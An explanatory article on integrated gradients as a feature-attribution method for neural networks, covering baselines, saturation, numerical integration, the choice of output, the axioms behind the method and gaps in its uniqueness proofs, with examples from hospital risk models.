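# Integrated gradients: attribution relative to a baseline, over time and for individual patients

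## Feature attribution and the problem with a single gradient

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining individual predictions of neural networks. It takes a network's output on one input, subtracts the output on a reference input, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the input's features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or a patient's laboratory results. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed the method at Google in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and gave it its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Others have since applied it to retinal photographs and electrocardiograms. The calculation takes only a few lines of code. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the baseline, which is harder when the input is a medical record covering several days and the network issues a new prediction every hour.

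Attribution methods treat a trained network as a function F that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns one number F(x), called the score. An image network might take 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) and return the probability that the picture shows a camera. A hospital network might take temperature, blood pressure and hundreds of other values and return a risk of death. The network computes the score using a great many internal weights, and nobody can read the reason for a particular score directly from them.

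An attribution is a second list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number measures how much its feature contributed to the score on this input. According to *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a large positive number means that the feature raised the output, a large negative number means that it lowered the output, and a number near zero means that it had no influence.

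Attributions describe the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists reading an attribution as a causal effect in the world among the common errors in applied papers. For example, *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts* (Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues, 2019) points out that doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, so the drug is associated with a high risk of death even though it reduces that risk. A model may well use the drug as a sign of danger, and an accurate attribution will then give it a positive score, but that score is not a reason to stop the infusion.

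### From linear models to gradients

Attribution is easy for a linear model, F(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The contribution of feature i is its coefficient times its value, wᵢxᵢ. Take F(x) = 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂ with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 10. The first coefficient is five times the second, but each feature adds 1 to the output of 2. A feature's contribution depends on its value in this case as well as on its coefficient, which describes how strongly the model responds to the feature in general.

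The products work as an attribution because they add up exactly to F(x) − b, and because no feature's share depends on the values of the others. The constant b is the output when every feature is zero, so the products are already relative to an all-zero input, although people who use them seldom think of them that way.

A deep network has no single coefficient per feature. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each partial derivative is a slope, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a very small amount and all other features stay fixed. In a linear model this slope is wᵢ everywhere, but in a deep network it varies from one input to the next, and the gradient at x gives the best linear approximation to the network near x. Standard software computes all n slopes in one backward pass through the network, so the gradient takes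 very little computation.

An obvious first attempt at attribution is to multiply each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call this a reasonable starting point, but for nonlinear models the products generally don't add up to the output. For F(x) = x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and the product is 18, while the output is only 9. The product is too large because the slope at 3 is steeper than the average slope between 0 and 3. In trained networks, the better-documented error is the opposite one, where the slope at the input is too shallow.

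### Saturation

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. Layers of weighted sums with ReLUs between them can approximate complicated functions, but they create flat regions.

Sundararajan and colleagues show the consequence with a network of one input and one ReLU:

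f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

When x is below 1, the quantity 1 − x is positive and the ReLU passes it through, so f(x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x, with slope 1. When x is above 1, the quantity 1 − x is negative and the ReLU returns zero, so f(x) stays at 1. The output therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, and x must account for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the gradient times the value, so an explanation based on either would attribute no effect to x.

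This flattening of the output near the input is called saturation, and it can occur without a sharp corner. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to about 0.993 at x = 1. The slope at x = 1 is about 0.034, so gradient times value recovers about 3 per cent of the change.

Whether saturation matters in practice depends on how often real networks operate in their flat regions. Sundararajan and colleagues tested this in 2016 on a 22-layer GoogLeNet image classifier, which sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They scaled the brightness of thirty random images from zero (black) up to its actual value and recorded the winning category's score along the way. The score flattened for all thirty images, and for most of them at around a fifth of full brightness.

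The softmax, the network's last step, converts the raw scores of all categories into probabilities between 0 and 1, so it must flatten near 1. But the raw scores and the activity of the intermediate layers flattened too, and the effect appeared even in images whose final probability was well below 1, so the softmax can't be the only cause. The researchers guess that slopes go flat once the network has learned a feature well and the input lies far from the boundary between categories. If they are right, good training does not remove saturation and may even cause it.

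In the same experiment, the gradient pointed to the wrong part of one picture. The network labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with the largest gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network was relying on the background, the researchers blacked out those regions and ran the picture again. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966.

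Blacking out pixels is a crude test because it produces pictures unlike any in the training data, and a fall in the score could reflect that strangeness. The strangeness less easily explains a score that holds steady. The gradient picture was misleading probably because almost all the slopes were tiny at full brightness, so the ranking compared only the small gradients that remained. This result comes from one photograph, and the researchers judged their other examples by eye. The evidence for the flattening is stronger, since Sturmfels and colleagues also found it in a later network, Inception V4.

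The gradient still correctly describes what a very small change to the input would do, but it is a mistake to use it to explain why the output is as high as it is. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a patient with a temperature of 102°F, for whom a slightly higher or lower reading may hardly affect the predicted risk. If the doctor last saw the patient at 98°F, the temperature has since crossed the fever threshold of 100.4°F. The risk may have risen a good deal as it did so, but the gradient at 102°F doesn't reflect that crossing.

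### The need for a reference point

Calling a risk score high, or blaming a temperature for it, requires a comparison, which in the fever example is with 98°F. Sundararajan and colleagues include a baseline in their definition of attribution because a person who blames an outcome on a cause has in mind, at least implicitly, how things would have gone without the cause. The baseline x′ is an input that represents this absence. An attribution explains the difference F(x) − F(x′) by dividing it among the features. In the ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the difference is 1 and the single feature receives all of it. IG computes these shares from the average slope between baseline and input, whereas the gradient method uses only the slope at the input.

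Research on how people explain things to each other leads to a similar conclusion. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews work in philosophy and psychology and finds that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" means "Why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unsaid. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, apply this to attribution using the example of grading software that gives a student's work a B+. The student presumably wants to know why it did not get an A−. Comparing the work with A− submissions, rather than with all submissions, answers that question.

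Merrick and Taly also measured how much the choice of reference can matter, using a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. The model gave one high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. They divided up this score with Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory that, like IG, needs a reference. Compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each received an attribution of 0.00 to two decimals. Compared with only the accepted applications, whose average was 0.05, the same features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, together nearly a third of the gap. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons. Someone who saw only the first comparison would have concluded that credit score and income played no part in the rejection.

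The literature does not always distinguish between two ideas of a reference. One is absence, where the baseline should contain no information, as a black image is supposed to for object recognition. The other is contrast, where the baseline should be whatever the person asking wants to compare the input with, and may contain a great deal of information. Merrick and Taly explicitly prefer the second. The first looks more objective, but it requires a neutral input, which is hard to find for data other than images, and often for images too. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a blood sugar of zero, which does not represent a missing measurement because it would be fatal.

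Like IG, all of these are local explanations, meaning that each concerns one prediction, for one applicant or one patient. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over many inputs. In a linear model, the coefficient wᵢ is global because it holds for every input, while the product wᵢxᵢ is local because it holds for only one. For complex models, people often build global explanations from local ones. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) notes that many common tools average the absolute value of each feature's local scores across the training data, although the local methods were never meant for this. Taking absolute values discards the sign. A feature that raises the risk of half the patients by 0.3 and lowers that of the other half by 0.3 gets a global score of 0.3, which doesn't tell a doctor whether the feature raises or lowers a particular patient's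 risk.

### Models that follow a patient over time

In the examples so far the input arrives all at once. An electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's dated measurements, diagnoses, drugs and procedures, grows throughout a hospital stay. A common way to handle it is a recurrent neural network, which processes the record one step at a time. At step t the network combines the new input xₜ with its hidden state hₜ₋₁, a list of numbers that summarises everything up to the previous step. The result is a new hidden state hₜ, from which the network computes a risk pₜ. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for early detection and prediction of acute kidney injury* (2025) sets out a typical version:

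hₜ = LSTM(xₜ, hₜ₋₁),  pₜ = σ(W hₜ + β)

LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a widely used design whose gates control what enters and leaves the hidden state. W and β are learned weights. The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number into a probability, and it also saturates. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50 per cent and about 0.02 at a risk of 98 per cent. This alone tends to make gradients small for the patients with the highest predicted risk.

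Because the hidden state carries over, a score at noon can depend on a blood test from the previous morning. An attribution for one score therefore needs an entry for every feature at every time step, or d × T numbers for d features and T steps. It also has to handle gaps, because doctors don't order every test every hour. Hardt and colleagues describe a common encoding that uses two numbers per step for each laboratory test. The first is the rescaled result, or zero if there was no test. The second records whether the test took place, so that the network can distinguish a true zero from a missing result. The second number is also informative because doctors tend to order tests when they are worried.

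Models of this kind have existed for some years. *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Clinical Decision Better?* (2021), a review, describes a recurrent network by Tomašev and colleagues that predicted acute kidney injury in six-hour steps from the records of 703,782 adult patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. It predicted 55.8 per cent of inpatient episodes in advance. Some models are now approved products. *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours* (2026) reports a trial of one, a device that combines an LSTM network with a gradient-boosting model and recalculates a score from 0 to 100 whenever new data come in. Gradient-boosting models normally consist of decision trees, whose output changes in steps and has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so IG could explain only part of such a system.

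Much of the research on explaining these models uses one public dataset, MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). Johnson, Pollard and colleagues compiled it from the routine records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and described it in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (2016). Its adult records cover 38,597 patients, 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 intensive care stays from 2001 to 2012. The median intensive care stay lasted 2.1 days, and 11.5 per cent of the adult admissions ended in death in hospital. To protect privacy, the compilers shifted each patient's dates by a single random amount, which preserved the order of events and the intervals between them. Researchers can use the data after taking a course on protecting human subjects and signing a data use agreement.

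An average admission in MIMIC-III has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements, far more than a doctor could review when an alert goes off. The dataset also reflects the equipment and testing habits of a single hospital. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, is much larger, with about 364,600 patients and 94,500 intensive-care stays according to *M3* (2026), but it comes from the same hospital.

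## How integrated gradients are computed

IG multiplies the change in each feature by the average slope between baseline and input. For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The first factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the feature's change from its baseline value. For a patient with a temperature of 102°F and a baseline of 98°F, it is 4 degrees.

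The path from the baseline x′ to the input x consists of the intermediate inputs x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. At α = 0.25, every feature is a quarter of the way from its baseline value to its actual value. The path is a straight line because all features change in proportion. For a photograph with a black baseline, the path consists of the same photograph at increasing brightness.

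The integral gives the average slope for feature i along the path, because α covers an interval of length 1. For a linear model the attribution is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is the coefficient times the value when the baseline is all zeros. For F(x) = x² at x = 3, where slope times value gave 18 instead of 9, the slope along the path from 0 is 6α. Its average is 3, and multiplying that by the change in x, which is also 3, gives the correct 9.

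The formula also fixes the problem in the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with baseline 0 and input 2. Along the path x = 2α, the slope is 1 for the first half, where x is below 1, and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which equals the entire rise in the output.

### Why the attributions add up

The attributions always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. The proof takes two steps of calculus. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at position α on the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). As α grows, each feature moves at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes:

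g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). On the right, each term of the sum becomes the IG formula for one feature. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness alone determines the attribution when there is only one feature, but with several features it fixes only the total, and the path determines how that total is divided among them. For example, if F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), the output rises from 0 to 6 along the path (2α, 3α).

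- The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α on the path and averages 1.5. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α on the path and averages 1. The feature changes by 3, so its attribution is 3 × 1 = 3.

The two attributions add up to 6. Multiplying each value by the slope at the input would give 6 for each feature and a total of 12, twice the output. The attributions are equal because the path is straight. A curved path would give the same total but divide it differently between the features.

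The proof requires a continuous function. The corners of a ReLU are not a problem, because the slope is undefined only at isolated points, but jumps are. If a model's output jumps from 0 to 1 when a credit score crosses a threshold, the slope is zero on both sides of the threshold, so IG gives the credit score an attribution of zero even though it caused the whole change. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which considers IG for US banks' stress tests and loan-loss forecasts, finds this a serious restriction because such models often sort loans into buckets.

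Completeness also lets users add attributions together. In an image, the attributions of a pixel's three colour values sum to an attribution for the pixel. Language models represent each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, whose attributions sum to an attribution for the word or part. Sundararajan and colleagues summed attributions for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. In one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46 per cent of the network's score, and all other pairs together accounted for −3 per cent.

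### The algorithm

Nobody can write down the integral of a typical deep network as a formula, so software approximates it by computing the slope at a limited number of points:

1. Choose the output F, the baseline x′ and the number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, form the intermediate input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the network on each intermediate input and compute the gradient of F there with a backward pass.
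4. Average the m slopes of each feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the sum with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ too much, raise m and return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 5 amount to the formula

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

This is a Riemann sum, which replaces the area under a curve with m rectangles. It is a right-hand sum because it uses the slope at the far end of each interval. In the example x₁x₂ with 10 steps, α runs from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so its average is 0.55 instead of 0.5. Each attribution is then 3.3 and the total is 6.6. With 100 steps, each attribution is 3.03 and the total is 6.06. The sums are too high because the slopes rise along the path.

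The error in this example is 6/m, where m is the number of steps, so doubling m halves the error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured roughly the same halving for a variant of IG on synthetic data with 100 features. With one step, the total is 12, the same as for slope times value. Sarpong and Commey point out that slope times value is IG with an all-zero baseline and one step.

The computation takes about m times as long as a single gradient, but the intermediate inputs do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. One gradient is enough for a ReLU network with no constant terms, because doubling the input doubles the output and the slopes stay the same from zero to the input. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, credit this shortcut to *Fast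 Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021). It works only with a baseline of zero, and most networks have constant terms.

### The completeness gap and the number of steps

Step 6 gives the completeness gap, which is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and F(x) − F(x′). In the example, the gap is 10 per cent of the output change with 10 steps and 1 per cent with 100. Feng and colleagues prove that, for a Riemann sum, the gap equals the error in integrating the total change, g′(α). For a continuous model, the gap therefore shrinks to zero as the number of steps, m, grows. A gap that remains however many steps are added suggests that the model's output is discontinuous somewhere.

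Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum to within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they described as highly nonlinear. Later papers report a similar range. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* used 128 steps for AlexNet, an early image classifier, after comparing the results with those from 300. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) needed about 500 steps for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and used 1,000 for Qwen, whose gap took more steps to stabilise.

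The number of steps needed can also differ between calculations on the same model. *XU-RS* (2026) explained a language model's output against 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), an interactive tool for inspecting weather and climate models, uses 4 steps by default so that users don't have to wait. With 4 steps, its gap varies considerably from case to case.

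A large gap proves that the attributions are inaccurate, but they can also be inaccurate when the gap is small. For F = x₁² − x₂² with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the correct attributions are 1 and −1. A right-hand sum with one step gives 2 and −2, which are both wrong by a factor of two but still sum to the correct total, zero. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, note that positive and negative errors cancel in this way, so the gap is only a lower bound on the true error.

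Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how far approximate attributions can be from the exact values. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a straight path crosses a finite number of its linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece, so one gradient per piece is enough to compute the exact integral. They calculated exact attributions for three small image classifiers and compared them with approximations that used enough steps to pass the sum check. The approximate attributions were off by an average of 24, 25 and 45 per cent.

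Accuracy at a given number of steps, m, may partly be luck. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that for some images, 5 steps gave a very accurate answer while 4 or 6 gave a very poor one. Someone who raises m until the gap first looks small could therefore stop at a value that works only by chance. It is safer to check that the individual attributions, and not only their sum, stay the same when m increases further.

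### Better integration rules

Choosing better points or weights can improve accuracy without more computing time. The trapezoidal rule uses the average of the slopes at the two ends of each interval. For x₁x₂ it is exact with any number of steps, because the slopes rise linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted how many points their three classifiers needed to stay within 5 per cent of the exact attributions, leaving out images that needed more than 1,000. A left-hand sum needed 137, 150 and 269 on average, and the trapezoidal rule needed 92, 92 and 223. The exact calculation took between about 2,600 and 14,000 gradients. The trapezoidal rule did worse than the left-hand sum on some images.

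Gauss–Legendre integration uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights. With m points, it integrates any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. Captum, an open-source attribution library, uses it with 50 steps by default. The library's guide, *Integrated Gradients*, recommends it as the fastest to converge of the five available rules.

Feng and colleagues built a network to suit this rule. It processes graphs, such as molecules, using only polynomial operations, and the slopes along the path are polynomials of degree at most 15. Eight points therefore give the exact integral, apart from rounding. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of five benchmarks and rose on the fifth. However, ordinary IG with 50 points scored almost the same on these networks in tests that removed the highest-ranked parts of a graph, so the remaining numerical error hardly mattered for ranking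 features in these models.

Swain and Singhi instead move the points to where the slopes change fastest. In the image classifier Inception V3, the slopes change fastest at about a tenth of full brightness, when the picture first becomes recognisable to the network. With evenly spaced points, most of the computation is used on the flat stretch at higher brightness. Swain and Singhi find better positions once, from 200 images, and reuse them for all others. The table gives the average gap as a share of the output change.

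| Steps | Evenly spaced | Optimised positions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

The gain is large when there are few steps and disappears by 128 steps. Even at 128 steps, the average gap exceeds the 5 per cent limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

### Which output to attribute

IG explains a single number, but a classifier produces both a probability for each class and the underlying raw score, called a logit. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed probabilities, while Sarpong and Commey define the output as a logit. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the literature often does not clearly distinguish the two.

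For a model with one risk output, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Attributions of the probability are in percentage points of risk, which are easier to understand than the log-odds used for attributions of the logit. The same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in risk. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a risk of 2 per cent to about 5 per cent, but a risk of 50 per cent to about 73 per cent.

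Attributions of a probability can be hard to compare between inputs because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes a related method called DeepLIFT, gives the example of a sigmoid applied to x₁ + x₂. At the baseline, both features are zero and the output is 0.5. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost 1, and x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, the output is still almost 1, but each feature receives 0.25, so the attribution of x₁ has halved although its value has doubled. IG gives the same figures as DeepLIFT here. Attributions of the logit are easier to compare, since they would be 50 and 0 in the first case and 100 each in the second.

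In this example, the choice of output changes only the scale of the attributions within each case, but in general it can also change their ranking. The sigmoid is steepest at a risk of 50 per cent, so IG on the probability gives most weight to the part of the path where the predicted risk is near that value. A feature that acts mainly while the risk rises from 98 to 99.9 per cent can have a large attribution for the logit and a tiny one for the probability.

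*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes a further problem with using a single logit as the output when there are several classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two training runs can produce networks that give identical probabilities but whose logits respond quite differently to a feature. A feature that raises all logits equally has no effect on the classification, but it gets a positive attribution if the output is one logit. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients and probabilities for IG, which largely avoids that problem by averaging gradients over the path.

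Their argument holds for one logit taken alone. It doesn't apply to the difference between two logits, because anything added to both cancels out. It also doesn't apply to a model with a single sigmoid output, where the probability fully determines the logit. Many hospital risk models work this way, and for them the choice depends on which scale the reader needs.

Attributing the difference between two logits also helps explain why the model preferred one class to another. Suppose drooping ears add 2 to a network's logit for "beagle" and 3 to its logit for "English foxhound". Their attribution is +2 for the beagle logit alone and −1 for the beagle logit minus the foxhound logit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) applied IG to visual concepts instead of pixels and found this pattern in a real network. Several concepts drawn from beagle pictures raised both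 logits, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference, and one of them counted strongly in favour of the foxhound.

### Reading the scores

The sign of an IG attribution shows whether the feature's change from its baseline value had a net positive or negative effect on the output along the whole path. Interpreting it therefore requires knowing which output was used. In film reviews that a network had correctly labelled positive, Feng and colleagues found positive scores for words such as "moving" and negative scores for words such as "tragedy". In reviews labelled negative, "painful" and "mess" had positive scores because the output was now the logit of the negative class.

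The attributions divide up the effect of changing all the features together. They don't predict the effect of a further change. In the saturation example, the attribution is 1, but raising x above 2 has no effect. They also don't give the effect of undoing one feature's change. In the example x₁x₂, each feature has an attribution of 3, but returning either one to zero would lower the output by 6, because the product would then be zero.

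A score of zero may mean that the model ignores the feature, but it can also result from effects that cancel along the path. For example, if F(x) = x(2 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the attribution is zero.

A feature whose value equals its baseline always gets zero attribution, however heavily the model relies on it, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If the baseline for x₁x₂ were (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₂ would receive all 6 and x₁ nothing. If a patient's heart rate is 80 and the baseline is also 80, the heart rate gets no share of the risk score. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that with a black baseline, IG mostly failed to highlight dark objects in images, even when they were the subject of the picture.

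## The axioms behind the method and how far they single it out

Sundararajan and colleagues defend IG mainly with axioms, properties they think every attribution method should have. They had looked for experiments to compare attribution methods, but found none that could distinguish a bad attribution from an odd model or an artefact of the test, such as the unnatural look of a picture with blacked-out pixels. Whether a method satisfies an axiom can be proved without a dataset.

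| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. | Only the temperature has changed and the risk has risen, so temperature gets a non-zero score. |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. | For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², x₂ gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. | A network that computes 2x and one that computes x + x give x the same score. |
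| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. | Age gets 0.1 in one model and 0.3 in another, so it gets 0.2 in their average. |
| Completeness | The attributions sum to the change in output. | The risk is 5 per cent at the baseline and 30 per cent at the input, so the scores sum to 25 points. |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal baseline values and equal input values, they get equal attributions. | For x₁ + x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each feature gets 1. |

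IG satisfies all six wherever its integral exists. It depends on the network only through the slopes of F, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. The slopes of a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their slopes, and a feature with no effect has a slope of zero everywhere. Symmetric features that start and end at equal values stay equal along the whole straight path, so their slopes are equal. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Completeness implies sensitivity (a) because unchanged features get zero, so the one feature that changed gets the whole difference.

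### Why DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers to the input, both violate implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If x₁ is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks output 0. The networks therefore compute the same function. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, and IG gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

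DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each ReLU with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, both measured between the baseline and the actual input. In f, the input of the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half. DeepLIFT then halves the contributions of 3 and −1 that arrive there, which gives attributions of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. In g, the outer ReLU has a ratio of 1, so the contributions that arrive there, 2 and −1, are the attributions. The results differ because the flat stretch of the outer ReLU in f reduces both contributions, whereas the flat stretch in g is in a ReLU that acts on x₁ alone. LRP also gives different attributions for the two networks.

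Slopes avoid the problem because they obey the chain rule, so combining the slopes of a calculation's steps gives the slope of the whole, however the calculation is divided. Ratios over large changes don't generally obey such a rule when a step has several inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues worry that if a network has more weights than it needs, two training runs could produce the same function with different weights, and the two resulting networks could then receive different explanations. Training runs seldom end in exactly the same function, so the counterexample proves the fault exists but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

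Guided back-propagation, another method in this family, fails sensitivity (a) on the same network f. With x₁ fixed at 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2, but guided back-propagation gives x₂ zero attribution because it discards negative signals at each ReLU.

### Path methods and cost sharing

IG's straight line is one of infinitely many paths from baseline to input. For any smooth path γ(α), the corresponding path method gives feature i the attribution

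∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(α) dα

Here γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes. On the straight path this rate is constant at xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the formula becomes the IG formula. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction.

In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate how the path affects the attributions. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path crosses a square of area 1. With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path and that of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line attributes one half to each variable, while a path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

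Economists had worked on the same mathematics long before. Suppose several towns share a water system, town i demands xᵢ, and meeting all the demands costs F(x). The Aumann–Shapley method, based on theory that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974, charges each town its demand times the average marginal cost of that demand as all demands grow in proportion from zero. This is IG with a baseline of zero. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that a cost-sharing method satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods.

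Sundararajan and colleagues applied Friedman's theorem to neural networks. They stated that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, and that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The proof of the symmetry claim starts with a path other than the straight line from a baseline of all zeros to an input of all ones. Somewhere along this path, two features must have different values. Suppose x₁ is smaller than x₂ on a stretch that starts where both equal a and ends where they are next equal. One can then build a symmetric function that changes only on this stretch, where it equals (x₁ − a)(x₂ − a). Its slope in x₁ is x₂ − a, and its slope in x₂ is x₁ − a, which is smaller. So x₁ gets the larger attribution although the function treats both features alike, and the path violates symmetry.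 The product x₁x₂ would not be enough for this proof, because a path that bends to one side of the diagonal and then to the other can still divide the square in half, which gives both features equal attribution.

### Gaps in the uniqueness claims

Lerma and Lucas noticed that symmetry preservation constrains the path only when two features share both their baseline value and their input value. They constructed a rule that satisfies the axiom by using a straight path in those cases, but uses a curved one in all others. For x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), their rule gives attributions of 3.17 and 2.83, where IG gives 3 and 3. They call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines, which are simpler. Still, the axiom will rarely constrain the path for medical data, where features such as heart rate and sodium level rarely have the same baseline value and the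 same current value.

They also found a gap in the original conditions for completeness, which required the function to be continuous and to have a slope almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG would attribute none of that rise to the input. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring that the function's steepness be bounded, as it is for common networks, and that slopes exist at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), because the path runs along the line x₁ = x₂, where the slopes don't exist, so IG is undefined.

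Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* that the use of Friedman's theorem has a more serious flaw. Friedman assumed that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which permits paths that Friedman's assumptions exclude.

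Their counterexample is again x₁x₂, now with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Raising x₂ has no effect while x₁ is 0, raising x₁ then adds 1, and lowering x₂ back to 0 subtracts 1. The attributions are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. This path method satisfies all four axioms in the 2017 claim, but no average of monotone paths could give a negative attribution here, because the product never falls as either feature rises. The detour also gives −1 to x₂ even though x₂ has the same value in the baseline and the input. Completeness therefore doesn't guarantee sensitivity (a) for every path method, although the 2017 paper had suggested it does.

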